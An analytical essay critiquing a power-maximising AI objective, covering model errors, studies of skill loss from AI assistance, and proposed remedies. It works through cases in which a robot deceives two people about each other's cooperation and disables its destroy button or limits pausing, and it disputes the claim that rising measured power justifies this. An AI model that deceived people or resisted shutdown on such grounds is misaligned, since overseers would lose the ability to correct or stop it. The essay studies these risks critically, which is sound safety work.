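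The robot's total gives extra weight to whoever has less power, so the false beliefs score higher than either alternative. The robot could create these beliefs by telling each person that the other won't cooperate. The deception might not last, since each would soon see the other cooperating.

A further conjecture is that if the robot does research and tells people its findings, its own power could grow faster than theirs, because it may be the only one able to understand some of the findings.

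### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham derive the result about switching the robot off, at least for a simple model. A robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Each enabled button adds one bit to the person's power. The person loses d bits without the robot's help, temporarily if it is paused and permanently if it is destroyed. The robot expects the person to pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q at each step.

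They find that the robot usually disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button enabled, unless p, q or d is too large. In their numerical example, d is 10 and the robot allows pauses if p is below about 1 in 11. But the proof raises the number of bits to a negative power, whereas their objective raises 2 to minus the number of bits. With the objective as they define it, the robot allows pauses only if

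γ × p × (2^d − 1) < 1

When d is 10, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. The table gives corrected limits for γ = 0.99. The last column does not account for pauses.

| Bits lost without the robot | Pause button enabled if p is below | Destroy button enabled if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 1 in 590 |
| 3 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 12,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400,000 |

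The correction leaves the general pattern in place but makes the robot much less willing to be paused once people depend on it. Each additional bit of dependence roughly halves the rate of pauses it will accept. A robot that thinks people press the pause button at random half the time disables the button once its help is worth more than about 1.6 bits.

These limits are probably still too generous, because the model counts each button as a full bit even though the person may press some by mistake.

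### Whether a rise in measured power is a defence

Heitzig and Potham point out that manipulating beliefs or refusing to be switched off occurs only when it raises aggregate human power as they measure it, so they are unsure whether such behaviour is undesirable.

The same defence would apply to the agent that removes 18 buttons from a competent person, because that agent also acts only when measured power rises. If the human model is wrong, a rise in measured power doesn't show that anyone has gained.

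An accurate human model wouldn't settle the matter either. The two deceived people do succeed more often, but many would deny that the deception made them more powerful. A designer could add "not being deceived" to the list of possible goals, but gains on the many other goals could outweigh it.

The defence is weakest for the destroy button. The robot decides whether to disable it by estimating how much people would lose without the robot. People most need the button when the robot is faulty, and a faulty robot may get that estimate wrong.

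### People change when they get help

Assistance can also change people's abilities, so a model of their behaviour that was accurate at first can become wrong. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some practised with GPT-5 and the rest without AI, then everyone worked on three more problems alone.

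| Experiment | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone without earlier AI use | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without earlier AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first test | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second test | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Every difference was statistically significant except the skip rate in the second test. The first test may exaggerate the effect, because its entry rule screened out weak participants more effectively in the group without AI. The second test corrected this. In that test, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who said they had asked for hints. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

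The skipped problems matter because pol has to include giving up, as with the piano sonata. However, the sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, there was no penalty for skipping, and the researchers tested people immediately afterwards. The experiments don't show whether the loss lasts.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* shows how a model fitted to assisted behaviour can misjudge how well people do alone. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people logic puzzles in three phases, and some of them could ask an AI for help in the second phase only. Performance in the second phase overestimated how well people did alone in the third by 0.22 correctly placed objects a minute for those who had asked for help, and underestimated it by 0.15 for those who hadn't. People who spent more of their time working independently improved more, while the number of requests for help made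 no clear difference once the analysis controlled for that time. This too is a correlation, since people decided for themselves how long to try before asking.

Experienced professionals may also lose skill. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* describes a study of 19 Polish doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*, the 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors' work may have changed in other ways between the two periods, and the researchers concluded only that AI "might" reduce detection.

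Using AI can lower or raise people's unaided skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial in which high-school students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor later scored 17% lower in exams without it. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss. In another trial, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim that AI raises or lowers skill across the whole population. A designer therefore can't correct pol by subtracting a standard amount of skill for each year of AI use.

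### Delegated judgement

People can hand over decisions as well as skills. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or in which a person left value judgements or personal decisions to the AI. Some users asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

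The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because the conversations rarely show what people did next. They found that users approved of the flagged conversations more often than average, so an assistant trained to win approval could learn to encourage delegation. A human model trained on the messages these users sent would partly learn the assistant's choices instead of the users' own.

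Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill doesn't always disempower someone, and give the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. A power measure also shows no loss in this case, as long as the GPS works. Likewise, if an assistant measures human power on the assumption that it will always be available, the measure shows no loss when people forget how to manage without it.

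### Predictions that make themselves true

An agent's predictions can also change the person they describe. If a robot predicts that someone can't use a workshop safely and locks the tools away, the person never learns to use them, so the prediction comes true and the robot never sees evidence against it. Heitzig and Potham call such predictions performative. They suggest using the world model to answer counterfactual questions, such as what the person would do if the tools were unlocked. The answers would still have to come from data about people who had access to tools.

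The "convenient" but inaccurate models mentioned earlier could lead to what Heitzig and Potham call "wishful thinking". If training rewards the whole system for high predicted power, the system can raise the prediction by overestimating people's reliability instead of helping them. If an agent is penalised for its impact, either overestimating or underestimating their reliability can be convenient, because both can hide losses. A designer could reduce this risk by training the human model only to predict behaviour accurately, then checking its predictions against the behaviour of people the agent has never assisted.

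To keep the model current, someone also has to test what people can do without help. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to the results of these tests.

### Possible remedies

A designer who is unsure about β could give the agent a range of values and have it choose the action with the best worst-case result. The records of 100 hospital visitors were compatible with a β between about 2.5 and 3.8. For a menu, the worst case is always the lowest β, so the agent offers 11 buttons instead of 19. A person with a β of 2.5 gains 0.10 bits from this change, while a person with a β of 3.8 loses 0.40 bits. If the range extends down to 0, the agent leaves only one button.

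The designer could instead forbid any action that lowers power under any model in the range. This rule would stop an agent from removing a button if the range included an optimal human. But if the range included a human who acts at random, the rule would stop the agent from unlocking the door in the 2025 experiment, because doubling the number of cells makes each one harder to reach by chance. Either rule works only if the designer can justify the ends of the range.

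Soft maximisation limits how strongly the robot acts on its estimates. In Heitzig and Potham's policy, an action that scores one bit higher than another is 2^β_r times as likely, where β_r sets how strongly the robot maximises. In the 2025 paper's experiment, β_r ended at 5, which makes the better-scoring action 32 times as likely.

Setting β_r low does little to protect against large errors. An assistant that assumed an optimal human counted replacing 19 buttons with 1,000 as a gain of 5.7 bits. Even with β_r at 0.5, it would choose the 1,000 buttons about 88% of the time. About once in 33 decisions, the same setting would also lead it to choose an action it knew to be 10 bits worse.

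Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging deception with a penalty on the difference between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot's model predicts. This would discourage the lie in the cooperation example and give the robot a reason to share its model. But the penalty compares beliefs with the robot's model, not the truth, so if the model underrates someone's neighbour, the robot gains by persuading that person to underrate the neighbour too. It also doesn't cover lies about other things, such as whether a door is locked.

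The earlier accounts example shows how planning for a breakdown can discourage dependence. Suppose that if the robot does the accounts, they are right 99% of the time while it works and 30% of the time after it breaks down. If the person does the accounts and the robot only checks them, the figures are 90% and 80%. Checking gives a higher average success rate if the robot expects to be broken more than about 15% of the time.

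Heitzig and Potham propose setting the robot's assumed failure rate above 1 − γ per step. With a γ of 0.99, the robot would plan as if it had at least a 63% chance of failing within 100 steps, even if it were far more dependable. As a result, people would get less help than a reliable robot could safely give them.

They also propose a version in which the robot might become corrupted and start to minimise human power. This should make a working destroy button more attractive to the robot, though they don't recalculate the two-button result. Both versions depend on a human model that includes forgetting. If the model left out forgetting, the robot would estimate the person's success rate after a breakdown at 80% regardless of how it had helped before, and it would do the accounts itself unless it expected to be broken all the time.
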